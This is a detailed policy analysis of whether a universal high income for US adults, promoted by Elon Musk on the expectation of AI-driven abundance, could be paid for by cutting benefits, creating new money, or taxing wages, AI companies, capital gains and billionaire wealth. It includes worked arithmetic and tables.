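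Apart from anything DOGE saved elsewhere, larger savings would have to come from pensions and health care. Social Security costs nearly $1.7 trillion a year. CBO puts federal subsidies for health insurance at 7.4% of GDP in 2026, or about $2.4 trillion, some of it as tax breaks. Ending both would free about $4.1 trillion a year, enough to pay each adult $15,000 or cover 42% of the gross cost of a $36,000 payment.

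Older and disabled people would lose the most from such a swap at the lower payment levels. When Hoynes and Rothstein wrote, the average Social Security pension was $1,368 a month and the average disability insurance benefit was $1,063, both more than $12,000 a year. Older people would also lose their public health insurance, and many have existing illnesses that make private insurance hard to buy. Even if they could buy it at close to its expected cost, the average senior's income from government benefits would fall by more than a third.

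Many poor families would be worse off too, because money that now goes mainly to them would be spread over everyone. *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) argues against universal payments because paying more people leaves less for those with the greatest need.

The political scientist Charles Murray has argued that replacing existing programs could roughly pay for a basic income. Hoynes and Rothstein do not find support for this in their estimates. They explain that Murray would abolish many more programs, including federal student loans and farm price supports, and would pay less. He proposes $10,000 a year for citizens aged 21 and over, with half of it phasing out as income rises above $25,000.

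Ending existing benefits is easier to defend when the payment is large. A retired couple receiving $72,000 a year could give up their pensions, buy health insurance and, in most cases, still come out ahead, although a person with very expensive medical needs might not. But the savings would cover less than half of the $9.7 trillion needed.

### What if AI makes the economy much larger?

GDP is now about $120,000 per adult, so the gross cost of paying every adult $36,000 a year would be about 30% of GDP. If AI doubled the economy while prices and the number of adults stayed the same, that share would fall by half, to about 15%.

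| Payment per adult | Economy today | Twice as large | Five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 10% of GDP | 5% | 2% |
| $36,000 | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| $62,400 | 52% | 26% | 10% |

In an economy five times as large, $36,000 payments would amount to about the same share of GDP as the federal deficit does now. The government might not have to raise tax rates. Federal revenue is 16.7% of GDP, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, and the same share of the larger economy would be about $27 trillion. If other spending stayed at $7.4 trillion, the government could pay every adult about $72,000 a year with the rest. In an economy twice as large, it could pay about $12,500.

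This is the best argument that growth could make a high income affordable, but it holds only if revenue keeps up with GDP. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, revenue could grow much more slowly than the economy unless Congress changes what it taxes. Other spending will probably grow too, since health care and pensions tend to cost more as a country gets richer.

The calculation also assumes that the payment stays at $36,000 while average income grows fivefold. Recipients could buy as much as $36,000 buys today, but they would fall far behind everyone who owned part of the AI economy and might struggle to afford things that machines cannot make more of, such as land in a popular city. If Congress instead raised the payment in line with GDP per adult, each person would eventually get about $180,000 a year, and the gross cost would stay at 30% of GDP however large the economy became.

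Growth also takes time. At 3.5% a year, the rate economists expected in Karger and colleagues' rapid AI scenario, the economy would double in about 20 years and reach five times its present size in about 47. At 10% a year, the lower end of Amodei's range, it would double in about 7 years and reach five times its present size in about 17. Musk expects money to stop mattering by 2036. For the economy to be five times as large by then, it would have to grow by more than 17% a year, starting now.

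## Could the government create the money without causing inflation?

The government could create the money without causing inflation if output grew fast enough to match the new money. Paying every adult $36,000 a year this way would require output to grow by about 41% in the first year. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

### Musk's argument

Musk described the idea on Peter Diamandis's podcast, *Moonshots*. Diamandis published the conversation in March 2026 and posted a clip of it on X in June. In the transcript, Musk says a universal high income means "basically just issuing money to people". He predicts that output will grow so much faster than the money supply that prices will fall. Later in June, Musk wrote on X, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," according to American Bazaar (2026).

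The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prices depend on how much money there is compared with the goods and services on sale.
2. AI and robots will make output grow much faster than the money supply.
3. Output will still grow faster when the government creates the money for the checks.
4. Therefore the checks will not cause inflation.

Musk states the first two premises but not the third, which depends on the size of the checks. In one year, creating $100 for each adult would hardly change the money supply, while creating $100,000 for each would more than double it. Musk has not named an amount, so nobody can say whether output would outpace the money he wants to create.

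Musk expects so much output because he thinks robots would remove the limit set by the number of workers. In a World Economic Forum transcript, he calculates output as the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and he predicts that robots will outnumber people. He told Diamandis that the economy would be at least ten times its current size in ten years, barring something like a third world war. That would take growth of about 26% a year.

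If Musk is right about how much production will grow, the economy could have too little money. With ten times as many goods and the same amount of money, prices would fall by about 90%. Total income in dollars would stay the same, but a company that had not raised its output would take in only a tenth as much money and still owe the same debts. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, describes the danger as weak demand followed by layoffs and bankruptcies. New money could prevent that, and sending it to households would be a simple way to put it into circulation while also supporting people without work.

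### The quantity equation

Economists express the link between money and prices as MV = PY. M is the amount of money, and V is its velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services. P is the price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of those goods and services produced in a year. Both sides equal total spending on that output.

M2, a common measure of money, includes cash, most bank deposits and the money market funds that ordinary savers use. It stood at $23.5 trillion in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. GDP is about $32.3 trillion, so velocity is roughly 1.4.

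For small changes, the equation has a simpler form:

inflation ≈ money growth + velocity growth − real output growth

In the third quarter, M2 grew at an annual rate of about 6.6% and velocity fell at a rate of about 0.4%. Real output grew by 4.3%, which leaves inflation of about 1.9%. The numbers always add up, because economists calculate velocity from the other three. The equation therefore cannot predict inflation without an assumption about how quickly people will spend new money.

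The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* describes Musk as arguing that the textbook rule about printing money "quietly breaks" when AI floods the economy with goods. But the rule already accounts for output. For the government to create the money without causing inflation, output would have to grow much faster.

### How fast would output have to grow?

If the government creates all the money for the checks, nothing else adds to the money supply (M2), and each dollar is spent as often as before, output must grow by the same percentage as M2 to keep prices steady.

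| Payment per adult | New money per year | Output growth needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 14% |
| $36,000 | $9.7 trillion | 41% |
| $62,400 | $16.8 trillion | 72% |

If the payment stays at $36,000, the required growth rate falls from about 29% in the second year to about 9% in the tenth, because each year's $9.7 trillion is added to a larger stock of money. The money supply would grow about fivefold over the decade, so the tenfold economic growth Musk forecasts would be more than enough to match it. The next table compares his forecast with growth of 3.5% a year, the rate economists expected in Karger and colleagues' rapid AI scenario.

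| Years of $36,000 payments | Money supply | Prices if output grows tenfold in ten years | Prices if output grows 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times today's | 12% higher | 36% higher |
| 2 | 1.8 times | 15% higher | 70% higher |
| 5 | 3.1 times | 3% lower | 158% higher |
| 10 | 5.1 times | 49% lower | 263% higher |

Even on Musk's forecast, prices would rise for the first two years before falling, as he predicts, and would stay above today's level until about the fifth year. With growth of 3.5% instead, a $36,000 check in the tenth year would buy only what about $9,900 buys now.

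If Congress raised the payment in line with GDP per adult, the required growth rate would not fall. The government would have to expand the money supply by about 41% every year, and prices would still rise by about 12% a year even with Musk's 26% growth.

These figures would look better if people saved much of the money, since velocity would fall. But people who expect prices to rise, or who believe Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, have a reason to spend sooner, which raises velocity.

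### How large a check could new money fund?

If output grows by 4%, the money supply can also grow by 4%, or about $940 billion, without raising prices. Divided among 270 million adults, that is about $3,500 a year each, or $290 a month. If output grows by 20%, new money could pay each adult about $17,400 a year, more than the 2024 poverty line for a person living alone.

The check could also grow with the economy. At 20% growth it would pass $36,000 in the fifth year, while at 4% that would take about 60 years.

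These are upper limits because they assume that all new money goes into checks. Normally banks create most new money by lending. When a bank approves a mortgage, it adds a deposit that did not exist before. M2 grew by $1.31 trillion in the year to October without any universal checks. To make room for the checks, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) would have to stop bank lending from adding to the money supply, probably with higher interest rates that would make it harder to buy a house or expand a business.

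### Is output outpacing money yet?

Output has not grown faster than money so far. M2, a measure of the money supply, rose by 5.9% in the year to October. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites an estimate that growth is slowing to 2.9%.

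Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more direct sign of AI's effect. In the third quarter, productivity rose 3.6% and the labor cost of each unit of output fell 0.7%, both at annual rates, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Musk's argument depends on this pattern, since businesses can hold prices down when each product costs less to make. But one quarter can mislead, and over the whole year productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

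There is little sign of the robots in manufacturing productivity, which rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter. Musk told Diamandis that Tesla would begin slow production of its Optimus 3 robot in the summer of 2026 and reach high volume about a year later. Optimus has had several production delays (Rogelberg, 2026).

Inflation is still above the Fed's 2% target. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that the Fed's preferred measure of prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, or 3.3% without food and energy. The better-known consumer price index rose 3.7% in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). These figures show that the deflation Musk expects has not begun, though they don't rule out that AI is holding prices down, since energy and tariffs explain part of the rise.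 Large amounts of new money would now add to inflation that is already too high.

Musk has acknowledged part of this. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that AI has not yet made output grow faster than the money supply, according to a transcript in the quotation archive PolitiQuote. He blames deficits of about $2 trillion for increasing the money supply. But a deficit does not create money by itself. When a saver buys a Treasury bond, the money moves from the saver to the government and then to whoever the government pays. The deficit in fiscal 2026 was well above the increase in M2.

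### Who can create the money?

Congress would first have to pass an appropriation, a law that authorizes the spending. The law could be permanent, as with Social Security, so Congress would not have to vote on the checks every year.

An appropriation allows the Treasury to spend money but doesn't supply it. The Treasury pays its bills from an account at the Fed, which it funds mainly through taxes and borrowing. The Fed can create money by adding to the reserves that banks hold in their own accounts there. Musk is right that the government can create money as an entry in a database, but the Fed controls that database.

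Under current law, the process would probably work like this:

1. Congress authorizes the checks.
2. The Treasury sells bonds to investors to raise the money.
3. The Fed buys the same amount of bonds from investors and pays with new reserves.
4. The Treasury sends the checks, and people deposit them in their banks.

After these steps, the public has more money in the bank, banks have more reserves and the Fed owns more government debt. The Fed can decide whether to take the third step because it must generally buy Treasury bonds from investors, not from the Treasury.

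The Federal Reserve would have little reason to agree to create the money now. Congress has instructed it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment. It raised interest rates in September (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*) and, according to Xinhua, was on course to raise them again in December. Creating $9.7 trillion would work against those increases.

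Some commentators have proposed getting around the Fed with a platinum coin. The Treasury can mint these coins at any face value, so in theory it could deposit a $1 trillion coin at the Fed and spend the proceeds. Paying for Musk's checks at the $36,000 level would take about ten of these coins a year. The Fed would still have to accept them, and the effect on prices would be the same.

Congress could also change the law and order the Fed to fund the checks. Investors might then expect Congress to ask for more money before each election, and they would demand higher interest rates to cover the risk of inflation. But voters can punish politicians for inflation. Cameron attributes the Democrats' victories in the House and Senate in November largely to anger about prices and the cost of living.

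### Would new money be cheaper than borrowing?

New money would save the government much less than it seems, because the Fed pays banks interest on their reserves. The Fed currently keeps short-term interest rates between 3.75% and 4%, and it pays banks about the same rate. Banks won't lend for less than they can earn safely at the Fed, so these interest payments keep other rates from falling below the Fed's target.

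Suppose the government creates $9.7 trillion for one year of checks and almost all of it ends up as reserves. At an interest rate of 3.9%, the Fed would owe banks about $380 billion a year. After ten years of checks, it would owe about $3.8 trillion a year. The Fed normally passes its profits to the Treasury, so its interest costs eventually reduce federal revenue. The government would be funding the checks with something very like short-term debt instead of long-term bonds, and its costs would rise whenever the Fed raised rates to fight inflation.

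The Fed could stop paying interest on reserves, but banks would then try to lend them or buy other assets with them. Short-term rates would fall toward zero, and the Fed would lose its main way of restraining spending just when it was most likely to need it. The government could instead force banks to hold reserves without interest. That would work like a tax, and banks would probably pass some of the cost on to depositors and borrowers.

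Paper money and coins pay no interest, so they are cheap for the government. But people want only a limited amount of cash. The amount in circulation rose by $69 billion in the year to October, about $257 for each adult.

### What robots can't make more of

Even if average prices stayed the same, some important prices could rise. Suppose households spend two-thirds of their money on things that robots can make and one-third on housing. If robot-made goods become 15% cheaper and housing becomes 30% more expensive, the average price does not change. But someone who spends half of a small income on rent is worse off, and landlords collect part of the value of the checks.

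Land is the clearest example. Robots could build more and taller apartments, which would lower rents where local laws allowed it, but they could not create more beachfront or another Manhattan. Nor could they give everyone the things people value because few others have them, so Musk's promise that anyone can have anything they can think of cannot be literally true. Still, a family with cheap food, transport and medical care might consider higher rent a fair trade.

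### The years before abundance

People may need the checks before robots produce the goods. According to the summary of *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026), a January episode of Diamandis's podcast, Musk expects a bumpy transition over the next three to seven years. He expects AI to replace office workers before manual workers, because software handles information more easily than physical objects. An accountant could therefore lose her job years before robots make her groceries or house cheaper.

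Diamandis raised this problem in the March conversation. He predicted two to five years of civil unrest, with payments like the COVID-era ones until falling prices brought a universal high income. Musk replied that people should not be complacent, then returned to the abundance he expects afterward. He did not explain how to fund the payments in the meantime.

Musk could reasonably reply that the checks need not raise prices if they replace lost spending. If software takes over the accountant's work, output does not fall, but she loses her wages and spends less. A check for part of those wages would restore some of that spending. This works if her former employer's shareholders save the money that used to pay her, but if they spend it, her check adds to total demand. A universal check would also go to everyone who still has a job, so at first most of the money would not replace lost wages.

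*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, agrees with Musk that AI will push prices down but questions whether it will cause mass unemployment. It points to translation, where AI has made services cheaper and people have bought more of them. Like Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, it predicts that new jobs will replace the old ones. One reason it gives is that people like dealing with other people.

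If Reason is right, the checks would mostly add to wages rather than replace lost income, so prices would rise more. Reason also warns that generous payments would discourage people from working when they should be looking for new jobs. The resulting drop in output would raise prices further. These objections matter much less if AI really can do nearly everything, since output would then depend little on whether people work. But they apply to the years before that, when Musk's plan is already weakest.

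### Would taxes still be necessary?

Widerquist, the basic income advocate, calls Musk's prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He says the government cannot rely on it year after year. People who gain from the checks will spend more, so at some point the government will probably have to get wealthier people to spend less. He thinks a well-targeted tax is the best way to do that.

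On this view, the purpose of the tax is to free up goods, even if the government can create all the dollars it needs. If a city has 100 apartments and a check lets ten more families afford one, the families can only bid up the rent unless someone builds more apartments or gives one up. A tax on people with second homes could free up apartments for those families.

With 20% growth, new money could cover about $4.7 trillion of a $9.7 trillion program without causing inflation. If taxes covered the rest, they would have to raise about $5 trillion a year, almost as much as all current federal revenue. With 4% growth, they would have to raise about $8.8 trillion. Borrowing from the public could replace some of the tax, though the government would owe interest on the debt. Only growth as fast as Musk predicts could eliminate the bill for taxpayers.

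It would be difficult to time a tax increase to control inflation, because prices can rise within months, while Congress often takes years to agree on a tax. A law could raise taxes or shrink the checks automatically when inflation passed a set level, but people who depended on the money would then lose income just as their bills went up.

Colliander reports that Sanjeev Sanyal, an Indian economist, argued with Musk on X and called the idea economically unsustainable. Colliander also mentions economists who fear that such payments could bankrupt governments. A government that owes only its own currency need not run out of it, so literal bankruptcy is unlikely. More likely, the checks would buy less each year and Congress would keep creating more money to restore their value. Musk would point to AI and robotics, which he told Kamath are "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the US debt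 crisis, according to Fortune (2025). His answer again depends on very fast growth.

### Who pays if prices rise?

If prices rise, people pay for the checks because their money buys less. If the government created $36,000 for each adult in a year when output grew by 4%, and each dollar changed hands as often as before, prices would rise by about 36%. The table shows the effect on five people, in today's prices, assuming that wages stay the same and bank deposits earn no interest that year.

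| Person | Value of the check | Loss from inflation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income or savings | $26,500 | $0 | +$26,500 |
| Worker earning $60,000 | $26,500 | $15,800 | +$10,700 |
| Worker earning $150,000 | $26,500 | $39,500 | −$13,000 |
| Retiree with $500,000 in the bank | $26,500 | $131,800 | −$105,300 |
| Investor with $10 million in shares that keep up with prices | $26,500 | $0 | +$26,500 |

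Inflation works here like a tax of about 26% on wages and bank deposits. Many poorer people would gain overall, because their check would be worth more than what they lose to inflation. Workers could recover part of the loss later by negotiating raises. People with fixed-rate mortgages and the federal government would gain, because they would repay their debts in dollars that are worth less. The bondholders who lent to them would lose.

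The investor in the table pays nothing. In reality, shares often fall when inflation surges and the Fed raises interest rates, but shareholders have some protection because companies can charge higher prices. Musk holds most of his wealth in shares. When Diamandis asked about his fortune, Musk said it represents a percentage of companies he built and is not "sitting in the bank account".

Ioana Marinescu, a University of Pennsylvania economist who has studied basic income, worries that the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems, Rogelberg reports. They might not have to pay if the government created the money and the growth Musk predicts did not happen. Inflation would then put much of the cost on people with savings accounts and salaries.

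## Could taxes on AI companies and their owners pay for it?

In today's economy, taxes on AI companies and their owners could fund a few thousand dollars a year for each adult, which is far short of a high income. They could fund much more if AI made the economy several times larger and the government could tax the people who gained most.

### How much revenue comes from wages?

About two-thirds of federal revenue comes out of paychecks. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, the government collected $3.66 trillion, 69% of it from income and payroll taxes withheld mostly by employers, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* attributes 51% of revenue to the individual income tax and a third to payroll taxes. But investors pay income tax too, so the withheld amount is a better guide to what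 wages contribute.

Taxes on owners bring in much less. Corporate income tax raised $210 billion in those eight months, under 6% of the total and 30% less than a year earlier. A likely reason for the drop is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it. Income tax on long-term capital gains and dividends raised about $271 billion in 2025, according to a Tax Policy Center estimate in viewfromthepeak's *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*. Tariffs cannot fill a large gap either. They brought in about $173 billion in fiscal 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down many of them and the government refunded $145 billion, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026).

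### What happens when AI replaces a worker?

An unmarried office worker who earns $120,000 owes about $17,600 in federal income tax if she takes the standard deduction. She and her employer also pay about $18,400 in payroll taxes. Together, these taxes would almost exactly cover one $36,000 check.

Her employer then replaces her with software. The employer saves about $129,000, including its share of the payroll tax, and spends $29,000 on the software. Its profit rises by $100,000, so it owes $21,000 more at the 21% corporate rate. After losing the taxes on her wages, the government still collects about $15,000 a year less than before, and the worker now needs a check too. The software supplier and the employer's shareholders may pay some additional tax, but the supplier can deduct its costs, and the shareholders may not sell their shares and owe tax on the gains for decades.

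RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. If monopolists own most AI systems, most of the lost wages would become profit, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. With more competition, companies would pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices, leaving less profit to tax.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, work out the limit of a wage tax. In their model, labor supply rises by ε percent when the share of pay that workers keep after tax rises by 1 percent. If capital receives a share α of output, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

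(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The top of the fraction is labor's share of output, and the bottom allows for people working less as the tax rises. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Labor's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that a wage tax can raise |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% of output |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

A $36,000 payment to every adult would cost about 30% of today's GDP. Once labor's share fell below about 35%, no wage tax could cover the payments, even if all the revenue went to them. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that total wages could still rise in dollars if AI made output grow fast enough.

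### Is labor's share falling?

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from producing the country's output, and it roughly equals GDP. The year 2026 is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of this income.

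That does not prove that AI is destroying jobs, because a surge in profits lowers labor's share even if every worker keeps the same job and pay. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically and stayed low for years. It thinks this is unlikely because most displaced workers will move to other occupations.

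A small decline in labor's share of income would also reduce federal revenue only modestly. The federal government now collects roughly 23 cents in withheld tax for every dollar of pay and benefits. If labor's share fell by ten percentage points and the government taxed the extra capital income at half that rate, it would lose about $370 billion a year, or 7% of its revenue.

Growth could more than make up for this. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that models economic policy, project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. Even that maximum would give each adult only about $800 a year. Iselin and Nunn warn in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) that revenue will rise less if more of the growth goes to capital. Axios cautions in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*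 (2026) that the outcome also depends on inequality among workers, since higher earners pay higher rates, and on how much the government spends on people who lose their jobs.

### A higher tax on corporate profits

The obvious way to tax AI wealth is to tax the profits of companies that make or use AI. Corporate tax raised about $310 billion in fiscal 2026, assuming its share of federal revenue was the same over the full year as in the first eight months. Even if companies didn't change their behavior in response, doubling the rate would raise at most another $310 billion, or about $1,150 per adult.

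OpenAI's April policy paper calls for relying more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains and less on payroll taxes, but Lichtenberg notes that it doesn't specify a corporate tax rate. The rate matters because a higher one could discourage companies from building the data centers and robots that are expected to make everyone rich.

Korinek and Lockwood would limit that damage by taxing rents more heavily than normal returns. A rent is any profit beyond what was needed to justify the investment. Suppose investors would build a data center for a return of 8% a year, and it earns 30%. The government could tax the extra 22 points heavily, and the investors would still have built it. Such a tax could raise a lot of money from AI if a few companies dominate the market and charge far more than their costs.

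The rent is hard to identify in practice. An investor who backs ten AI startups may lose everything on nine of them. If the government taxes most of the profit on the tenth and ignores the losses, the investor may not back any of them next time. The tax also raises nothing until companies make a profit. AI companies' share prices have soared, but Bunn and Muresiano (2026) write in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the companies' value "does not reflect taxable profits—yet". Daniel Bunn is the president of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simple taxes with low rates and few exemptions, and Alex Muresiano is an analyst there.

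### Khosla's plan for capital gains

The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, including a surtax on investment income, while the top income tax rate on wages is 37%. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wants to tax both kinds of income at the same rates. He would use the extra revenue to exempt everyone who earns less than $100,000 from federal income tax. He told Fortune that people with incomes above $10 million pay 40% of all capital gains taxes, and that the plan would work without raising the overall tax burden.

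The 40% figure shows who would pay, but not how much the change would raise. If the top rate rose to 37% plus the surtax, and investors sold as many shares as before, revenue from gains and dividends would grow by about $190 billion. But investors would probably sell fewer shares, because they can usually choose when to sell.

Even if Khosla's arithmetic works, his plan leaves no money for checks, because the new revenue pays for the tax cut. An income tax exemption would help low-paid workers while there are still plenty of them, but it would not help people who have lost their jobs and have no income. Khosla himself expects AI to be able to do 80% of current jobs by 2030. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has similarly proposed exempting the bottom half of earners, according to Axios.

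### Gains that owners never sell

Capital gains tax applies only when someone sells an asset. Suppose a founder's shares rise in value from almost nothing to $100 billion. She sells none, owes no tax on the gain and borrows against the shares to buy houses and planes. When she dies, her heirs can generally treat the shares as if they had bought them at that day's price, so nobody pays income tax on the $100 billion gain.

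Congress could tax such gains every year or when the owner dies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a national tax on billionaires that focuses on loans they take out against their assets, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). A tax on these loans would cover owners who borrow against their gains instead of selling, but not those who do neither.

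Taxing owners' unrealized gains could raise a large sum, but mostly only once. If nearly all of a $1 trillion fortune is untaxed gain, a 23.8% tax would raise close to $238 billion, or about $880 per adult. After that, only new gains would be taxable. An annual tax would also have to account for falling share prices. SpaceX shares lost more than a third of their peak value within months of the company's listing, and an owner taxed at the peak would reasonably expect money back.

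Such taxes are also politically difficult. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Biden's 2024 plan to tax gains on unsold assets pushed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to support Donald Trump.

### What would a wealth tax raise?

A wealth tax applies to everything a person owns, whether or not it has gone up in value. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for new taxes on wealth and on data centers so that Americans would share in the gains from AI. A bill she introduced in 2021 would have charged 2% a year on wealth above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion.

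Forbes counted 902 American billionaires in March 2025, worth a combined $6.8 trillion. Their fortunes have grown considerably since then. Musk's alone grew from about $700 billion in January 2026 to more than $1 trillion in June. The table assumes a round $10 trillion for all American billionaires and $1 trillion for Musk, and divides each amount among 270 million adults.

| Tax | Revenue | Per adult |
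|---|---|---|
| 3% of all billionaire wealth | $300 billion | $1,110 |
| 5% of all billionaire wealth | $500 billion | $1,850 |
| 5% of Musk's fortune | $50 billion | $185 |
| All of Musk's fortune | $1 trillion | $3,700 |
| All billionaire wealth | $10 trillion | $37,000 |

A one-time 5% tax would therefore pay for one check of $1,850. An annual 5% tax would pay for a check that size every year only if the fortunes grew by at least 5.3% a year before tax. If they did not grow, the check would shrink to about $1,170 by the tenth year.

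Musk's entire fortune would fund $36,000 payments for about five weeks. Taking every billionaire's entire fortune would fund them for just over a year. In practice, the government would raise less, because it would have to sell the shares and billionaires would no longer have the money to buy them.

A 5% tax on all billionaires would raise more than doubling the corporate tax. Bezos has said that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, and one person's tax bill, even Musk's, does look small when divided among everyone. That argument is weaker against a tax on all billionaires.

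A yearly wealth tax of a few percent can take most of what an investment earns. An owner who earns 7% on her investments and pays a 5% wealth tax keeps only 2%, as if she paid a 71% income tax. Some owners would invest less or spend more. Private companies are also hard to value, and a founder with little cash may have to sell shares to pay the tax. Letting owners pay in shares would solve the cash problem, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy that AI companies would pay in stock.

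The Constitution may also prevent a federal wealth tax. It requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on billionaires. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a wealth tax counts as direct.

### California's billionaire tax

Californians voted on a wealth tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth at least $1 billion a one-time tax of up to 5% on their entire fortune, not just the part above $1 billion. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the rate would have risen from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, so someone worth $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. The tax would have been due in 2027, based on wealth held at the end of 2026.

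A health care workers' union sponsored the California measure in response to federal cuts in health funding. Its campaign expected the tax to raise about $100 billion over five years from roughly 200 billionaires, which implies about $2 trillion of taxable wealth. The $100 billion would have been a large sum for California, but split among all American adults it would cover only a single payment of about $370 each.

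Much of the campaign was about whether billionaires would leave California. Emmanuel Saez, a Berkeley economist who supported the tax, and Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, who opposed it, disagreed about this. The measure applied to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so a billionaire who left in February would still have owed the tax.

But people who left would also stop paying California income tax. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* calls this a risk to future funding for state services, and adds that opponents would probably challenge the residency date in court. Ignoring interest, a $100 billion gain would be canceled out in 20 years if departures cost the state $5 billion a year, for example, or in a century if they cost $1 billion a year.

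Lichtenberg cites estimates that more than $1 trillion in billionaire wealth had left California by April, before the vote, and reports that Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had taken steps to cut their ties with the state. The estimates measure wealth, not lost tax revenue, and some billionaires may have left for other reasons. Khosla compared the state to "a junkie" looking for a one-time fix, and Newsom argued that billionaires could avoid the tax by moving.

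The Associated Press projected on November 9 that voters had rejected the measure. With about 60% of votes counted, 55.6% were against it, Backus (2026) reported in *California Prop 40 results*. The main opposition group had raised $333.1 million, mostly from billionaires, including $102 million from Brin. Opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The opposition group raised about a third of 1% of what the tax was supposed to raise, so the donors as a group paid little to avoid a large tax bill.

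The union says it may try again in 2028, so opponents can reasonably argue that a one-time tax might be repeated. Owners who expect another tax have more reason to leave.

The defeat is weaker evidence of whether a national tax would work. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so moving from Palo Alto to Reno would make no difference, and rich people who give up their citizenship can owe tax on their unsold gains. But a campaign for a national tax would face the same donors, and if they can win in California, which usually votes for Democrats, they may do even better in Congress.

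### Taxes on AI use and data centers

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to tax the use of AI directly. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he proposes a charge on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and on the computing power used to train and run the models. AI providers would pay it, at a higher rate when their customers are big corporations.

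Casar would spend the money on a jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. He rejects the idea that a basic income makes mass unemployment acceptable, because he thinks most people want useful work. But the government could instead use the same revenue to send people checks.

Unlike a profit tax, his tax would raise money even if AI companies cause layoffs before they make a profit. It would also reduce a bias in the tax code, since an employer now pays payroll tax on a worker but not on the software that replaces her. The government would adjust the rate to keep pace with job losses, much as each quarter it adjusts a fee on phone companies that subsidizes service for poor households.

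Casar does not propose a rate. Amodei, who also supports taxing AI companies, can imagine the industry taking in about $3 trillion a year. A 10% tax on that revenue would raise $300 billion, or about $1,100 per adult. Even a 100% tax, which would put the industry out of business, would not quite cover $12,000 for every adult.

A fixed fee per token would also be hard to set. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 fee is a 10% tax. If the price falls to $1, the same fee doubles the customer's cost. Companies could redesign their models so that each token covers more text, which is why Casar would measure computing power too. He would also need a way to charge companies that run a free model on their own computers instead of paying an AI provider.

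Bunn and Muresiano think taxes on tokens and computing power would penalize companies for adopting new technology. They point out that the federal government once relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because those were easy to collect, then moved to broader taxes as the economy modernized. In their view, a token tax would reverse that progress. Casar answers that slower adoption is one of his goals, since it would give workers more time to adapt. He also refuses to join what he calls a race to the bottom with China.

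Korinek and Lockwood partly agree with the Tax Foundation. They would tax tokens that people buy for their own use, such as through a chatbot subscription, but exempt businesses, because taxing business use makes production less efficient. Casar would do nearly the opposite and tax use by large corporations the most.

Earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which Korinek and Lockwood describe, gives some support to Casar's tax. When compensating workers who lose out is costly, taxing technology that replaces them can encourage companies to develop tools that help them instead. This stops working once machines can do nearly everything, because little human work is left to protect. Casar's tax therefore makes more sense in the early years than in the economy Musk predicts.

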